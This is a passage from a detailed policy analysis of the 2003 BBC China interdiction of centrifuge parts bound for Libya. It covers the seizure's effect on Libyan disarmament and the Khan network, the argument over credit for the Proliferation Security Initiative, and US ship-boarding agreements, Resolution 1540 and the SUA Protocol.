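American and Italian officials gave the captain a list of container numbers to unload, according to an account that RUSI cites. US military trucks then took the containers to a guarded, unmarked warehouse nearby. Most accounts report five containers, but one quoted by Arms Control Wonk reports six. Tobey adds that they were 40-foot containers and that the manifest listed their contents as "used machine parts". The officials who spoke to HeraldNet said the cargo was not on the manifest at all, but they may have meant only that nobody had declared it as centrifuge parts.

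Once the ship was in port, Italian officers could open the containers without asking Antigua and Barbuda, but they could keep the contents only if Italian law had been broken. The false description may have broken it, since SCOPE had only recently made the parts. India had seized cargo from the Ku Wol San on a similar ground. But the officials who spoke about the Taranto seizure did not say which Italian law they had relied on, so the legal basis for keeping the parts is less clear than the basis for opening the containers.

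Nobody tested that case in public. Libya was negotiating in secret with the United States and Britain and had good reason not to demand its centrifuge parts back, and Tahir could not have claimed them without exposing himself. The American government did not confirm the seizure until 31 December, after Libya had promised to disarm. The lack of a legal challenge is therefore weak evidence that the seizure was lawful.

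### What the parts were for

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium, meaning it raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A weapon typically needs uranium enriched to about 90% uranium-235.

Operators first turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature but becomes a gas when heated. They feed the gas into a rotor, a thin cylinder that spins at very high speed inside a fixed casing. The spin pushes the heavier molecules harder towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. A tube draws off this gas and sends it to another centrifuge, which repeats the process.

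Each centrifuge handles very little gas and enriches it only slightly, so a plant needs many stages in a row to reach a high concentration and many machines side by side to produce a useful amount. RUSI estimates that Khan had to buy or make about a million parts for Libya's 10,000 centrifuges, or roughly a hundred for each.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) uses the name L-2 for the centrifuge that Libya had ordered, the more advanced of two designs the network sold to the country. Two complete L-2 machines had arrived for testing in September 2000, and components for the main order began to arrive in December 2002.

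The Malaysian police listed nine kinds of part from the seized containers. These included 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, along with larger numbers of small items, such as 10,549 positioners and 4,525 flanges. The nine kinds add up to 25,442 parts, or about 2.5% of the million parts the whole plant needed. The true share may be higher, because the police introduced the list as "several items" and may have left some out.

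The shipment looks much larger when measured by casings, because the containers held enough outer casings for about 22% of the plant if each centrifuge takes one. Supplier records allow a rough estimate of how many casings the factory could have made in total. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a delivery note for an aluminium tube 2.3 metres long, which SCOPE would have machined into two casings. A tube of the size listed weighs about 80 kilograms, so the factory's 300 tonnes of aluminium could have made at most about 7,400 casings, even if none went to other parts. The seized casings were therefore probably at least 30% of SCOPE's total, and SCOPE did not have enough metal to make casings for all 10,000 machines.

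The containers held no rotors, so the parts in them could not have made even one working centrifuge. Rotors are among the hardest parts to make because they have to survive extreme speeds, and the police said SCOPE had neither the equipment nor the knowledge to produce them. The IAEA found that, as of December 2003, Libya had received no rotating parts for the main L-2 order. The seizure deprived Libya of a large batch of parts it needed, but Libya was still far from having a working plant.

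The network was also assembling other pieces of the plant elsewhere. The IAEA recorded in its May report that Libyan engineers had been in another African country studying a full set of supporting equipment for the 10,000 machines. Police later raided a factory near Johannesburg and found a two-storey steel processing system for the plant, packed in 11 freight containers for shipment to Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. The IAEA said in a second report that August that it was still investigating a shipment of equipment for handling uranium hexafluoride that had been meant for Libya but never arrived.

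The seized parts were also hard to recognise. The Malaysian police showed photographs of them to the country's atomic licensing board, whose experts replied that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components." The police used this to support their view that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. The experts had only photographs, however, and 2,208 each of three kinds of part suggests sets for a particular machine. Still, a customs officer who opened one box in a routine check would probably have seen only aluminium engineering parts. The officials at Taranto knew what they were looking for and which containers held it.

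### What the operation missed

SCOPE had sent three consignments to Dubai before the one the BBC China carried. The first left in December 2002, the month L-2 components started to reach Libya. The IAEA's May report does not trace individual boxes to the factory, but Libya had received a large number of components by the end of 2003, so some or all of the earlier consignments probably reached it. Tobey writes that the CIA dealt with the risk of waiting by watching Khan so closely that he "could pose little danger". The deliveries suggest that the surveillance was less effective than Tobey describes, or that the agency accepted that some shipments would get through so it could learn more.

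Tahir told the police that the BBC China was also carrying an aluminium casting and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier, for a workshop where Libya planned to make its own centrifuge components, and that the authorities let these through. He said he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from another Turkish supplier through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that these also reached Libya. The police found this "unusual" and suggested that the action against the ship deserved some scepticism. Tahir was a suspect with an interest in spreading the blame, but the IAEA confirmed that at least one other container had got past the authorities.

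That container held L-2 components and arrived in Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya had promised to disarm. In a footnote to its May report, the IAEA wrote that the container had "escaped the attention" of the authorities that seized the BBC China. Libya itself reported the arrival, and the container had left the country before the report came out.

The footnote does not make clear whether the container had been on the BBC China, but IAEA officials told Arms Control Today that it had. The Mail & Guardian also reported that it had been on the ship and that its contents came from Malaysia. But in a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder (2004), an expert familiar with the investigation said the components had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai.

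The container's Turkish origin is compatible with its presence on the ship, since the BBC China loaded its Libyan cargo in Dubai and Tahir said some of that cargo came from Turkey. Part of the L-2's motor assembly followed a similar route, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Aluminium motor housings were made in Switzerland and sent to Turkey, where another branch of the network installed the motors. The date is harder to explain, because the ship was less than two days from Libya when it diverted. The container should therefore have arrived in October, unless the crew unloaded it somewhere else first. The IAEA officials' statement makes it likely that the container was on the ship, but the unexplained five-month delay leaves some doubt.

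If it was on board, the officials may have missed it because they were working from a list of container numbers. There is no sign that they searched the rest of the cargo. A source at the Malaysian factory could have told them what SCOPE was sending, but would have been less likely to know what was coming from Turkey.

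## What the BBC China seizure changed, and whether the PSI deserves credit

The centrifuge parts that officials unloaded at Taranto could not have made one working machine, so losing them did little by itself to disarm Libya. But Bush administration officials said the seizure had helped persuade Gaddafi to give up his weapons programmes and had helped expose Khan's network, and they presented it as proof that the PSI worked.

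### The talks before and after the seizure

Libya had offered to bargain over its weapons long before 2003. Jentleson and Whytock (2005), in *Who "Won" Libya?*, trace secret talks with American and British officials back to May 1999. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that in the first round Libya offered to end its weapons programmes. The Clinton administration was more concerned with the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which destroyed an American airliner over Scotland and killed 270 people, and left the weapons for later. It suspended the talks in 2000 for fear of leaks during the presidential campaign, and the Bush administration resumed them in October 2001.

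The round of talks that ended in disarmament began in March 2003, as the Iraq war started. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. President Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, left the matter to their intelligence services, and Stephen Kappes of the CIA led for the Americans. According to Tobey, the two sides met in April, May and August without agreeing on verification. Libya wanted a sign of good faith first, and Kappes would offer nothing until the United States could see the programmes for itself. In early September Gaddafi met Kappes in Tripoli. He bristled at the word "inspections" but said that "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable.

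The BBC China reached Taranto about a month later, and on 7 October a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence. American and British experts visited Libya from 19 to 29 October. The Libyans were evasive, especially about the nuclear programme, so Kappes and his British colleague went back to them in late November with more evidence. When the experts returned from 1 to 12 December, Libya admitted that it had a nuclear weapons programme, bomb-design material from Khan and 25 tons of mustard agent. On 16 December, negotiators in London spent six hours on what Libya would say in public. Blair telephoned Gaddafi two days later, and Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

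Libya did not give up all its chemical weapons. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared.

### How far the seizure moved Libya

Bolton said in September 2004 that the seizure had played "a major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision, but he was badly placed to know. Jentleson and Whytock report that British officials persuaded the White House to keep him off the negotiating team, and that he apparently heard of the December agreement only shortly before the announcement. He had also helped create the PSI, which he credited with the seizure.

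The timing is better evidence. Wright (2004), in *Seizure Helped Speed Libyan Cooperation on Weapons*, reported that Libya had set no date for a visit by experts before the seizure, and that inspectors were in the country within two weeks of it. By Tobey's dates, they arrived 16 days after the seizure and 12 days after the confrontation in Tripoli. Since six months of meetings had produced no date, this strongly suggests that the seizure made Libya act sooner.

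It does not show that Libya would otherwise have refused. In TIME's *Behind Gaddafi's Diplomatic Turnaround*, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said that a letter from Blair, delivered on 6 September, had already cleared the way for the experts by accepting Gaddafi's conditions. *From the Shores of Tripoli*, an article on the negotiations, also reports that Libya had agreed to a visit in principle but had not scheduled it. Paula DeSutter, an assistant secretary of state, claimed that Libya let in the first Americans only after the seizure, but Kappes had met Gaddafi in Libya a month before it.

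A presidential commission on American weapons intelligence reviewed the episode in *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of its 2005 report. It called the operation "a critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes to outside scrutiny, because the parts were definitive proof of secret uranium enrichment. This claim is narrower than Bolton's, since a government can let inspectors in and still hope to keep something back. Much of the commission's evidence is classified. Jentleson and Whytock reach the same verdict, but they quote the commission to support it, so their agreement adds little evidence.

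The proof mattered because the Libyans consistently confessed only what the Americans and British already knew, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a chapter in a book on coercion. The seizure made it pointless to deny the centrifuge order. An American official quoted by DW said that Tripoli "saw how much we knew about what they were doing". But the Americans did not know everything. According to RUSI, the CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million, and when its officers put this figure to the Libyans, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

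But the same habit limits how much the seizure can explain. Libya withheld information about its nuclear work even during the October visit, and gave a fuller account only after seeing more evidence in November. The two governments evidently had other material they could have used if the BBC China had reached Libya.

Some American officials had feared the seizure would do harm, and one told Wright that it "could have derailed the effort". TIME also reported that it put the talks in jeopardy. Saif al-Islam told the magazine that MI6 officers flew to Tripoli at once to assure the Libyans that the disarmament plan could go ahead. He said the seizure added pressure on Libya to come clean, but the lack of bullying afterwards reassured his father. Saif al-Islam had an interest in presenting his father as reassured rather than cornered. Still, his account and the official's fear both suggest that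 how the governments handled the seizure mattered, as well as the seizure itself; a triumphant press conference in October, for example, might have ended the talks.

Jentleson and Whytock give more weight to sanctions and diplomacy. The UN had suspended its sanctions in 1999, when Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects, but the United States kept its own and tied them to the weapons programmes. American companies had built much of Libya's oil industry, and the country could not modernise it without them. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had gone to junkyards to recondition discarded parts. Jentleson and Whytock argue that this pressure worked once the United States limited its demands to a change of policy, offered something in return for each concession and stopped seeking Gaddafi's overthrow. Libyan negotiators repeatedly asked for reassurance that the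 United States was not seeking to overthrow him.

Sanctions can explain why Gaddafi wanted a deal, but they explain less well why he stopped hiding the centrifuges when he did. Libya was getting richer. Its oil revenue rose from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year between 2000 and 2003. It also kept buying centrifuge parts while it negotiated, and American officials guessed that it was hedging its bets.

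Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a scholar of the Libyan programme, interviewed officials in Tripoli in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she describes the renunciation as "a decision long in the making", which its supporters persuaded Gaddafi to accept by promising an economic upturn. She does not mention the seizure. Her interviews are among the closest evidence of Libyan thinking, but the officials felt humiliated by suggestions that they had acted out of fear, which gave them a reason to play down anything that looked like coercion. She also considers the nuclear programme a failure, and the American commission thought slow progress might have been one of Gaddafi's motives. Yet Saif al-Islam and the programme's head both told her that Libya had been five years from a weapon, and if they believed this, they thought they were giving up something valuable.

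Bush and Cheney credited the Iraq war for Libya's decision to disarm. Cheney often pointed out that Libya announced the decision only days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. According to TIME, the capture at first led Gaddafi to try to postpone the announcement, because he did not want to look frightened. The invasion may have helped bring Libya back to negotiations in March 2003, but Libya had made its first offer four years earlier.

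Sanctions and years of diplomacy probably gave Libya its reasons to disarm, and the seizure probably made it admit more, and sooner, than it had planned. How much sooner is unknown. Nothing in the Libyan accounts suggests that Gaddafi would have kept the programme if the ship had reached Libya.

### What the parts did to Khan's network

Before the seizure, American and British officials knew a great deal about Khan that they could not easily use, because showing another government a stolen drawing or describing a conversation might reveal who had supplied it. RUSI explains that the captured parts gave them tangible proof of the network's activities, so they could show what they knew without compromising some of their sources and methods. Any government could examine the parts. The Malaysian police, for instance, could start from them and the factory's own records without learning how the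 CIA had known which ship to stop.

Seizing the parts could help conceal who the informant was, but not that there was one. Urs Tinner, who seems likely to have been the source, did not stay in Malaysia to be questioned. Arms Control Wonk relays a Der Spiegel report that he left in November 2003, taking his personnel file and a hard disk. The CIA and MI6 first approached the Malaysian police that month.

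The Americans approached Pakistan's leader before the seizure. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, and even President Pervez Musharraf was wary of crossing him. Tobey writes that Bush and Tenet expected the seizure to alert Khan, so they tried to turn Musharraf against him first. In New York on 25 September 2003, Tenet showed Musharraf blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him that Khan was selling Pakistan's secrets. "We know this because we stole them from him," Tenet added. Musharraf replied that he would take care of it.

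The seized parts seem less essential than RUSI suggests, because Tenet had already told Musharraf that the CIA had infiltrated Khan's operation. The seizure may still have made it harder for Musharraf to delay. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, was in Islamabad on 6 October with even stronger evidence, though Tobey does not say whether it included anything from the ship.

Pakistan arrested Khan in early 2004, and he confessed on television soon afterwards. By then Libya had also admitted buying bomb-design material from him, so Musharraf faced evidence from one of Khan's own customers. The seizure contributed to this indirectly, to whatever extent it had hurried Libya's admission. American officials were still publicly protecting Pakistan at the end of December 2003. They insisted to Wright that the shipment had not come from there, which was true of the parts made in Malaysia,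 but they left out who had organised the sale.

Centrifuge parts were still reaching Libya in March 2004, so the seizure alone did not stop the network's deliveries. The network collapsed because governments arrested its members, which years of spying had largely made possible. Britain's Butler review of weapons intelligence, which The Independent reproduced, called the uncovering and dismantling of the network "a remarkable tribute" to that work. The seizure mainly affected when governments acted, because they had little to gain by waiting once Khan knew that someone was watching him.

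### The argument over credit

The Bush administration credited the PSI as soon as it confirmed the seizure. On 31 December 2003 Adam Ereli, a State Department spokesman, said it showed that the PSI was "robust". Two months later Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said the PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. Newspapers repeated the claim, as did scholars including Jentleson and Whytock. The British government was more careful. In January 2004 a member of parliament asked the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, about the ship. Straw mentioned that Britain took part in the PSI, but he withheld any details of the operation and did not say that it had been a PSI one (Hansard 2004).

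Boese investigated the claim in 2005 for Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association. John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, told him that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and had grown out of earlier efforts to track Khan. Wolf still called the PSI a "very important initiative if made to work". A foreign official who knew about the operation agreed that it was not part of the PSI, though it matched the "spirit of PSI".

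Rice's wording changed while Boese was working on the story. In late May 2005, as secretary of state, she still called the seizure a very important success of the PSI, and wrongly said that the cargo had come from North Korea. On 31 May she said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action". Kerr (2005), in *PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills*, noticed the change and wondered what had prompted it. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, said that other efforts against Libya and Khan had contributed, so the department did not want to call the seizure "solely a matter of" the PSI, which was then at an early stage.

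Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, defended the original claim. He told Boese that when several PSI members stop a shipment together, it "becomes impossible to say" whether the operation was a PSI interdiction. The PSI existed to make such cooperation easier, he said, so the department would count any success by its members as a success for the PSI. He was right that there is no formal way to tell, because the PSI has no procedure for approving operations. But his rule would also credit the PSI with seizures that its members would have made anyway. Boese points out that Germany and other countries stopped weapons-related shipments before the PSI existed.

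CIA officials disagreed about whether the PSI deserved credit for the seizure. Tenet wrote in his memoir that catching the ship had "almost nothing to do with that program", and recalled that Bolton had planned a press conference to claim credit for it. Kappes told Tobey that the PSI was "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". Tenet had his agency's reputation to protect, and he described the PSI as two years old when it had existed for four months, so he may not have followed it closely. Kappes, as a CIA official, had less reason to exaggerate the role of a State Department project, but he was running the talks with Libya, and he did not explain how the PSI had helped get the ship into port.

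The dispute continued for years. Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* reports that in 2008 Robert Joseph, who had helped design the PSI and led the American side at the London talks, co-wrote a newspaper article that again implied the seizure was a PSI success.

### Would the ship have been stopped anyway?

The label matters less than whether any step in the operation would have failed if the PSI had never existed.

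Finding the cargo would not have depended on the PSI. The commission's *Case Study* says that by 2000, three years before Bush's speech in Krakow, American intelligence had uncovered Libya-bound shipments of centrifuge technology from Khan's network.

Next, American and British officials needed Germany to ask the ship's owner to change its course, and the owner needed to agree. Neither Germany nor the owner had an obvious reason to refuse if the PSI had not existed. Germany had a record of stopping such cargoes, and the PSI's Statement of Interdiction Principles placed no duty on a private shipping company.

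Italy then had to let the ship in and open the containers, which its powers over foreign ships in port already allowed. It might have hesitated over the legal and political risk, and its promise in Paris a month earlier may have made the decision easier. But Spain had taken a much bigger risk when it boarded the So San at American request, six months before the PSI began. The exercises PSI members had started to hold didn't help, because they mostly rehearsed boardings at sea and nobody boarded the BBC China until it was in port.

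The best case for giving the PSI some credit is that it may have sped up the response. Tobey argues that before the PSI, American officials had too often tracked a shipment and then lost it because "the goods moved faster than the diplomacy". A government that has already promised to help, and has named someone to take the call, can answer more quickly. The ship was less than two days from Libya when it turned back, so a slow answer could have lost the cargo. But none of the officials whom Boese and Tobey quote describes anyone using a PSI contact or procedure.

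Tobey, who served on Bush's National Security Council staff and is sympathetic to the PSI, reaches much the same conclusion. He thinks the ship would "almost certainly" have been stopped without the PSI, and that the PSI almost certainly made stopping it easier. He is just as sure that Libya was watching the PSI and expected its future purchases to become harder, but he offers no Libyan testimony for this.

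The plan's weakest point was its reliance on BBC Chartering. If the company had refused to divert the ship, the PSI could have done little to help get permission to board it. In October 2003 the ship's flag state, Antigua and Barbuda, was not among the PSI's eleven members, and the United States had not yet signed a ship-boarding agreement for weapons cargo with any flag state.

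## The ship-boarding agreements and the treaties around them

Four months after the BBC China docked at Taranto, the United States signed its first ship-boarding agreement for weapons cargo, with Liberia. A ship-boarding agreement is a binding treaty between the United States and a flag state that sets out how to request and grant permission to board a suspect ship. In the Statement of Interdiction Principles, PSI members had promised only to "seriously consider" such requests. The agreements add named officials, time limits and rules on who decides what happens to the cargo.

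### The eleven agreements

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States signed eleven ship-boarding agreements in six years. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands signed in 2004; Croatia, Cyprus and Belize in 2005; Malta and Mongolia in 2007; the Bahamas in 2008; and Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2010. The total was still eleven in 2018, and there is no sign of a twelfth. Liberia has since signed another maritime agreement with the United States, but it targets illegal fishing, drug trafficking and piracy, according to the Liberian Ministry of Information's *Liberia, U.S. Sign Landmark Shiprider Agreement to Boost Maritime Security*.

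American officials started with the largest ship registers. More ships sailed under Panama's flag than any other, according to a White House statement of May 2004 (The American Presidency Project, 2004). Liberia had the second-largest register. Panamanian and Liberian ships also brought more tonnage into American ports than ships of any other flag, according to *"Proliferation Security Initiative" for Searching Potential WMD Vessels* (2004), a note in an American law journal. In August, *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004) announced the third agreement. By 2018, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands had the world's three largest registers by tonnage.

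Existing ties to the United States also helped. Panama's agreement amends a 2002 arrangement with the US Coast Guard. Liberia's register is run by a US-based company, the Liberian International Ship & Corporate Registry, and MarineLink, a shipping news site, reported that the company's staff worked with the State Department on the text of Liberia's agreement.

The agreement does not seem to have driven shipowners away from Liberia's open registry, which earns its fees from foreign owners who might dislike boardings. Liberia's government now describes the register as the world's largest. The Liberian company's chief executive presented the agreement as a selling point and said that its ships would feel safer "under the US security umbrella", though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

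Focusing on open registries makes sense because one signature from a large registry covers thousands of ships, whose owners' governments might take much longer to persuade. This is a better argument for the focus than the 2012 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the Congressional Research Service cites in support. The study estimated that ships under flags of convenience accounted for over 70% of reported sea shipments of destabilising military equipment, dual-use goods and narcotics over two decades. A similar share of all commercial ships fly a foreign flag, so the figure does not show that these ships smuggle more than others.

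All of the eleven partners except Croatia are on the Congressional Research Service's list of open registries in the PSI. The list also includes six countries that had no boarding agreement in 2018: Cambodia, Georgia, Honduras, Moldova, Sri Lanka and Vanuatu. Honduras was among the five flags of convenience that appeared most often in the 2012 study, and the So San was on Cambodia's register. Since ships can easily change registers, a smuggler who knows which countries have boarding agreements can pick the flag of a country without one.

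Some agreements also did not enter into force when they were signed. A February 2011 printout of the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (2008) still marks the agreement "not in force", two and a half years after it was signed. Croatia's agreement took 21 months to enter into force. Malta's took nine, and the Maltese Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Agreement concerning Cooperation to Suppress the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2007) lists it as still effective. The Marshall Islands avoided the wait by applying its agreement provisionally from the day it was signed.

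### How a boarding would unfold

The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) is almost identical to Liberia's, except that it allows four hours for an answer instead of two. Suppose an American warship on the high seas meets a Marshall Islands freighter carrying the container of precision-machined parts from the earlier example.

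The Americans first need reasonable grounds to suspect "proliferation by sea", which means carrying weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems or related materials to or from a state or group of proliferation concern. Related materials can be equipment "of whatever nature or type", so long as it is related to such weapons and destined for use in making or delivering them. The equipment therefore does not have to be on any control list, but the Americans need some reason to think it is going to a weapons programme.

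The agreement covers only ships that are in commercial or private use and outside every country's territorial sea. It also excludes a ship on the Marshall Islands register that is temporarily under the flag of a non-party country through a bareboat charter, which is a lease of the ship without its crew.

The US Coast Guard then sends a request to the Marshall Islands' Commissioner of Maritime Affairs. For a Liberian ship, the request would go to the registry company. The request should give the ship's name, position, home port, origin and destination, and the basis for the suspicion. An officer can make it by telephone and confirm it by fax or e-mail. Explaining the suspicion may be awkward if it comes from a spy, as it probably did with the BBC China, and the text does not specify how much the Americans must reveal.

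The commissioner's office must acknowledge the request immediately, and the four hours run from that acknowledgement, so they never start if the office doesn't acknowledge the request. To guard against this, the agreement requires both governments to keep contact points that can receive and answer requests at any time. A freighter making 15 knots would cover only 60 nautical miles in four hours.

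If the ship is on the register, the Marshall Islands can search it with its own officers, let the Americans do it, search it jointly or refuse. If the ship is not on the register, the Marshall Islands can reject its claim to the flag. The ship may then count as stateless, and a warship can board it under the general law of the sea.

If four hours pass without any response, the agreement treats the Americans as having permission to board, check the ship's papers, question the people aboard and search. Lawyers call this deemed consent. The clause does not mention detention, which explicit consent could cover, so read literally, the Americans would still need permission to hold the ship if they found the parts. The clause may not apply if the office confirms the ship's nationality within four hours but does not answer the request to board, because the office has then responded. The text sets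 no second deadline for that answer.

The boarding party may carry arms. It should avoid using force except when needed for its own safety or when someone obstructs the search, and then it may use only as much as is reasonably necessary. It must also take care not to endanger the ship, for instance by stopping it in a busy shipping lane, and must let the master contact the owner or the flag state.

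If the search finds the parts, the Americans may, with the Marshall Islands' permission, hold the ship, cargo and crew while waiting for instructions. The Marshall Islands keeps the primary right to seize the cargo, arrest the crew and prosecute. It can waive this right, at first orally, and let the United States apply American law.

If the suspicion was wrong, the owner can claim for damage or undue delay, provided the ship did nothing to justify the boarding. The claim falls under the law of the country that carried out the boarding, so the owner of a Marshall Islands ship boarded by the United States would have to rely on American law. The two governments must discuss compensation if either asks, but only where the boarding party broke the agreement or acted improperly or unreasonably, so an honest mistake might not qualify. Some later partners got better terms. The Croatia agreement and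 *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005) added "unfounded suspicions" to the grounds for such talks, and the Bahamas agreement requires the boarding country to provide "effective recourse" when its grounds prove unfounded.

### What silence means

The agreements differ most in what happens when a flag state does not answer a request to board. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Croatia* (2005) forbids boarding without express written permission, unless international law otherwise allows it. The department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) falls between the Croatia and Marshall Islands agreements on this point.

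| Agreement | Time to answer | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia and Panama | Two hours from acknowledging the request | Silence counts as consent |
| Marshall Islands | Four hours from acknowledging the request | Silence counts as consent to a search |
| Belize | Two hours from acknowledging the request | The Americans must try to find out why. If they can't reach anyone, they may board to check the ship's papers, and may search if these show that the ship is Belizean |
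| Bahamas | Two hours from the request, to confirm nationality only | The text attaches no consequence to silence |
| Croatia | Four hours from receiving a written request | The Americans may not board |

Belize also has up to two hours to acknowledge a request, so an answer could take four hours in all. Belize may ask for more time or information. Croatia can demand evidence that is "sufficiently reliable", attach conditions to its permission, and suggest waiting until the ship reaches its next port. Its agreement excludes ferries on international routes in the Adriatic and Croatian ships in the country's fisheries protection zone, unless the two governments agree otherwise in a particular case.

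Deemed consent prevents a late or missing reply from blocking a boarding. A small registry may have nobody available to make the decision, or its officials may prefer to let the ship sail on without having to refuse the United States. Under the Liberian model, a government that wants to stop a boarding has to say so. The rule may even suit a government that does not mind the boarding but would rather not be seen to approve it.

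The Croatian model keeps the flag state from consenting by accident, but it also gives an unanswered e-mail the same effect as a refusal. That may matter less for Croatia, which can have its own navy do the boarding and names the navy's commander as the official who answers requests. No version of the agreement lets the United States board a ship if the flag state refuses. The Arms Control Association described the Liberian agreement as one under which the United States would ask for permission case by case, which is accurate even though Liberia's silence counts as consent.

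### Limits and use

According to the State Department's *Ship Boarding Agreements*, either government may ask to board the other's ships, so the Marshall Islands' police could in theory ask to search an American freighter. In practice, nearly all requests will come from the side with a navy on the high seas.

Other PSI members get no boarding rights from these treaties. A British frigate that met the same Marshall Islands freighter would have to ask for permission in the ordinary way, with no deadline for a reply. It could carry an American boarding party if the governments agreed, because the Marshall Islands agreement allows teams to work from other countries' ships. The Arms Control Association noted that Panama and Liberia were free to make similar deals with other PSI members, but a full set of two-country treaties between twenty navies and eleven flag states would require 220 agreements.

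The agreements also do nothing about a ship flying the flag of the country that is buying or selling the weapons. *The U.S.-Led Proliferation Security Initiative and UNCLOS*, an article that defends the PSI's legality, concedes that the law of the sea might protect a North Korean ship that openly declared a cargo of Scud missiles for Yemen. It suggests following such a ship and asking for an inspection when it reaches port, as the United States did with the Chinese ship Yinhe in 1993.

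The agreements also don't cover coastal waters. In the spring of 2004 the United States proposed that its special forces help police the Malacca Strait, which runs between Indonesia and Malaysia. According to Ahlström, neither country would accept this. Governments seem more willing to let foreign officers board ships that merely fly their flag than to let those officers into their own waters.

The most serious limit is that the cargo may be legal. The State Department modelled the agreements on its treaties against drug smuggling, but nearly every country bans cocaine, while centrifuge parts are often legal to own and ship. A boarding will therefore not necessarily lead to seizure, as the Congressional Research Service warns. Had the So San been sailing under the flag of a country with such an agreement, Spain's commandos could have boarded at America's request and with the flag state's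 permission, and the missiles might still have gone to Yemen. For the missiles to be seized, the flag state would have needed a law against carrying them, or would have had to waive its rights in favour of an American law that applied. It might also have argued that Scuds with conventional warheads were not delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction.

There is little public evidence that anyone has used the agreements. The best-known possible case is the M/V Light, which Belize gave the United States permission to board in 2011. Other requests may have gone unreported, since PSI members generally keep their operations secret, and some smugglers may have avoided these flags, but outsiders can't check either possibility. In 2010 the United States signed an agreement with Antigua and Barbuda, the BBC China's flag state, so American officials would at least know whom to contact if a shipping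 company refused to turn such a ship around today.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council could have dealt with many of these limits at once, because it can bind every UN member. It adopted Resolution 1540 by consensus on 28 April 2004, between the signing of the Liberian and Panamanian agreements. The resolution requires all states to control weapons of mass destruction and related materials within their borders, police those borders, and set up export and transshipment controls.

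These duties address the gap in Malaysia's export controls that let the BBC China's centrifuge parts leave the country. Once a country with such a gap passes the law the resolution requires, its customs officers can hold a shipment without involving a foreign navy.

The resolution is much weaker on cargo that has already left, where it only "calls upon" states to cooperate within existing law. This wording is closer to an appeal, although *The U.S.-Led Proliferation Security Initiative and UNCLOS* describes it as an obligation on port states.

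American drafts had been stronger. According to the Congressional Research Service, they called on states to interdict weapons shipments if necessary, but the drafters removed "interdict" because China objected. A legal study, *The Proliferation Security Initiative: A Tentative Assessment*, says Russia objected too. Russia joined the PSI a month after the vote, so it evidently did not object to every kind of interdiction.

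How much the deletion mattered depends on what the draft would have done. Ahlström writes that the American wording would have provided authority to interdict suspect ships, which could have allowed boardings without the flag state's consent. The Congressional Research Service's description suggests only a call to act. If the resolution still required states to respect international law, such a call would have left flag states with the same right to refuse boardings. It would have given the PSI a useful political endorsement, and China's resistance shows that governments did not consider the word harmless.

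### The SUA Protocol

The United States and its partners also tried to change a 1988 treaty on crimes at sea, such as hijacking a ship. It is known as the SUA Convention, short for "Suppression of Unlawful Acts". Members must either prosecute suspects or extradite them to a country that will. An October 2005 protocol added carrying weapons of mass destruction, or certain materials for making them, to the list of crimes.

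Unlike the boarding agreements, this creates an offence that each member must write into its own law. For equipment like the parts in the container, the offence requires that the goods contribute significantly to designing, making or delivering a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and that the person shipping them intend them for that purpose. A prosecutor might struggle to prove that intent against a ship's captain who thought he was carrying used machinery, but could have a good case against a middleman like Tahir.

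The protocol also creates a boarding procedure, which the Congressional Research Service compares to the American agreements. A member that suspects another member's ship asks that member to confirm the ship's nationality and then to authorise a boarding. By default, the Croatian rule applies, and nobody may board without express permission. A member can instead adopt the Marshall Islands rule by notifying the head of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, that four hours' silence will count as consent. It can also give general permission in advance. A single treaty thus lets each flag state decide how much control to keep. Any member can use the procedure, whereas each American agreement gives its two parties rights only against each other.

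Critics of the draft said it was too vague, might obstruct legitimate trade, and should not be negotiated at the International Maritime Organization. The final text exempts some nuclear trade that is lawful under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, which has never joined that treaty, considered the exemption discriminatory.

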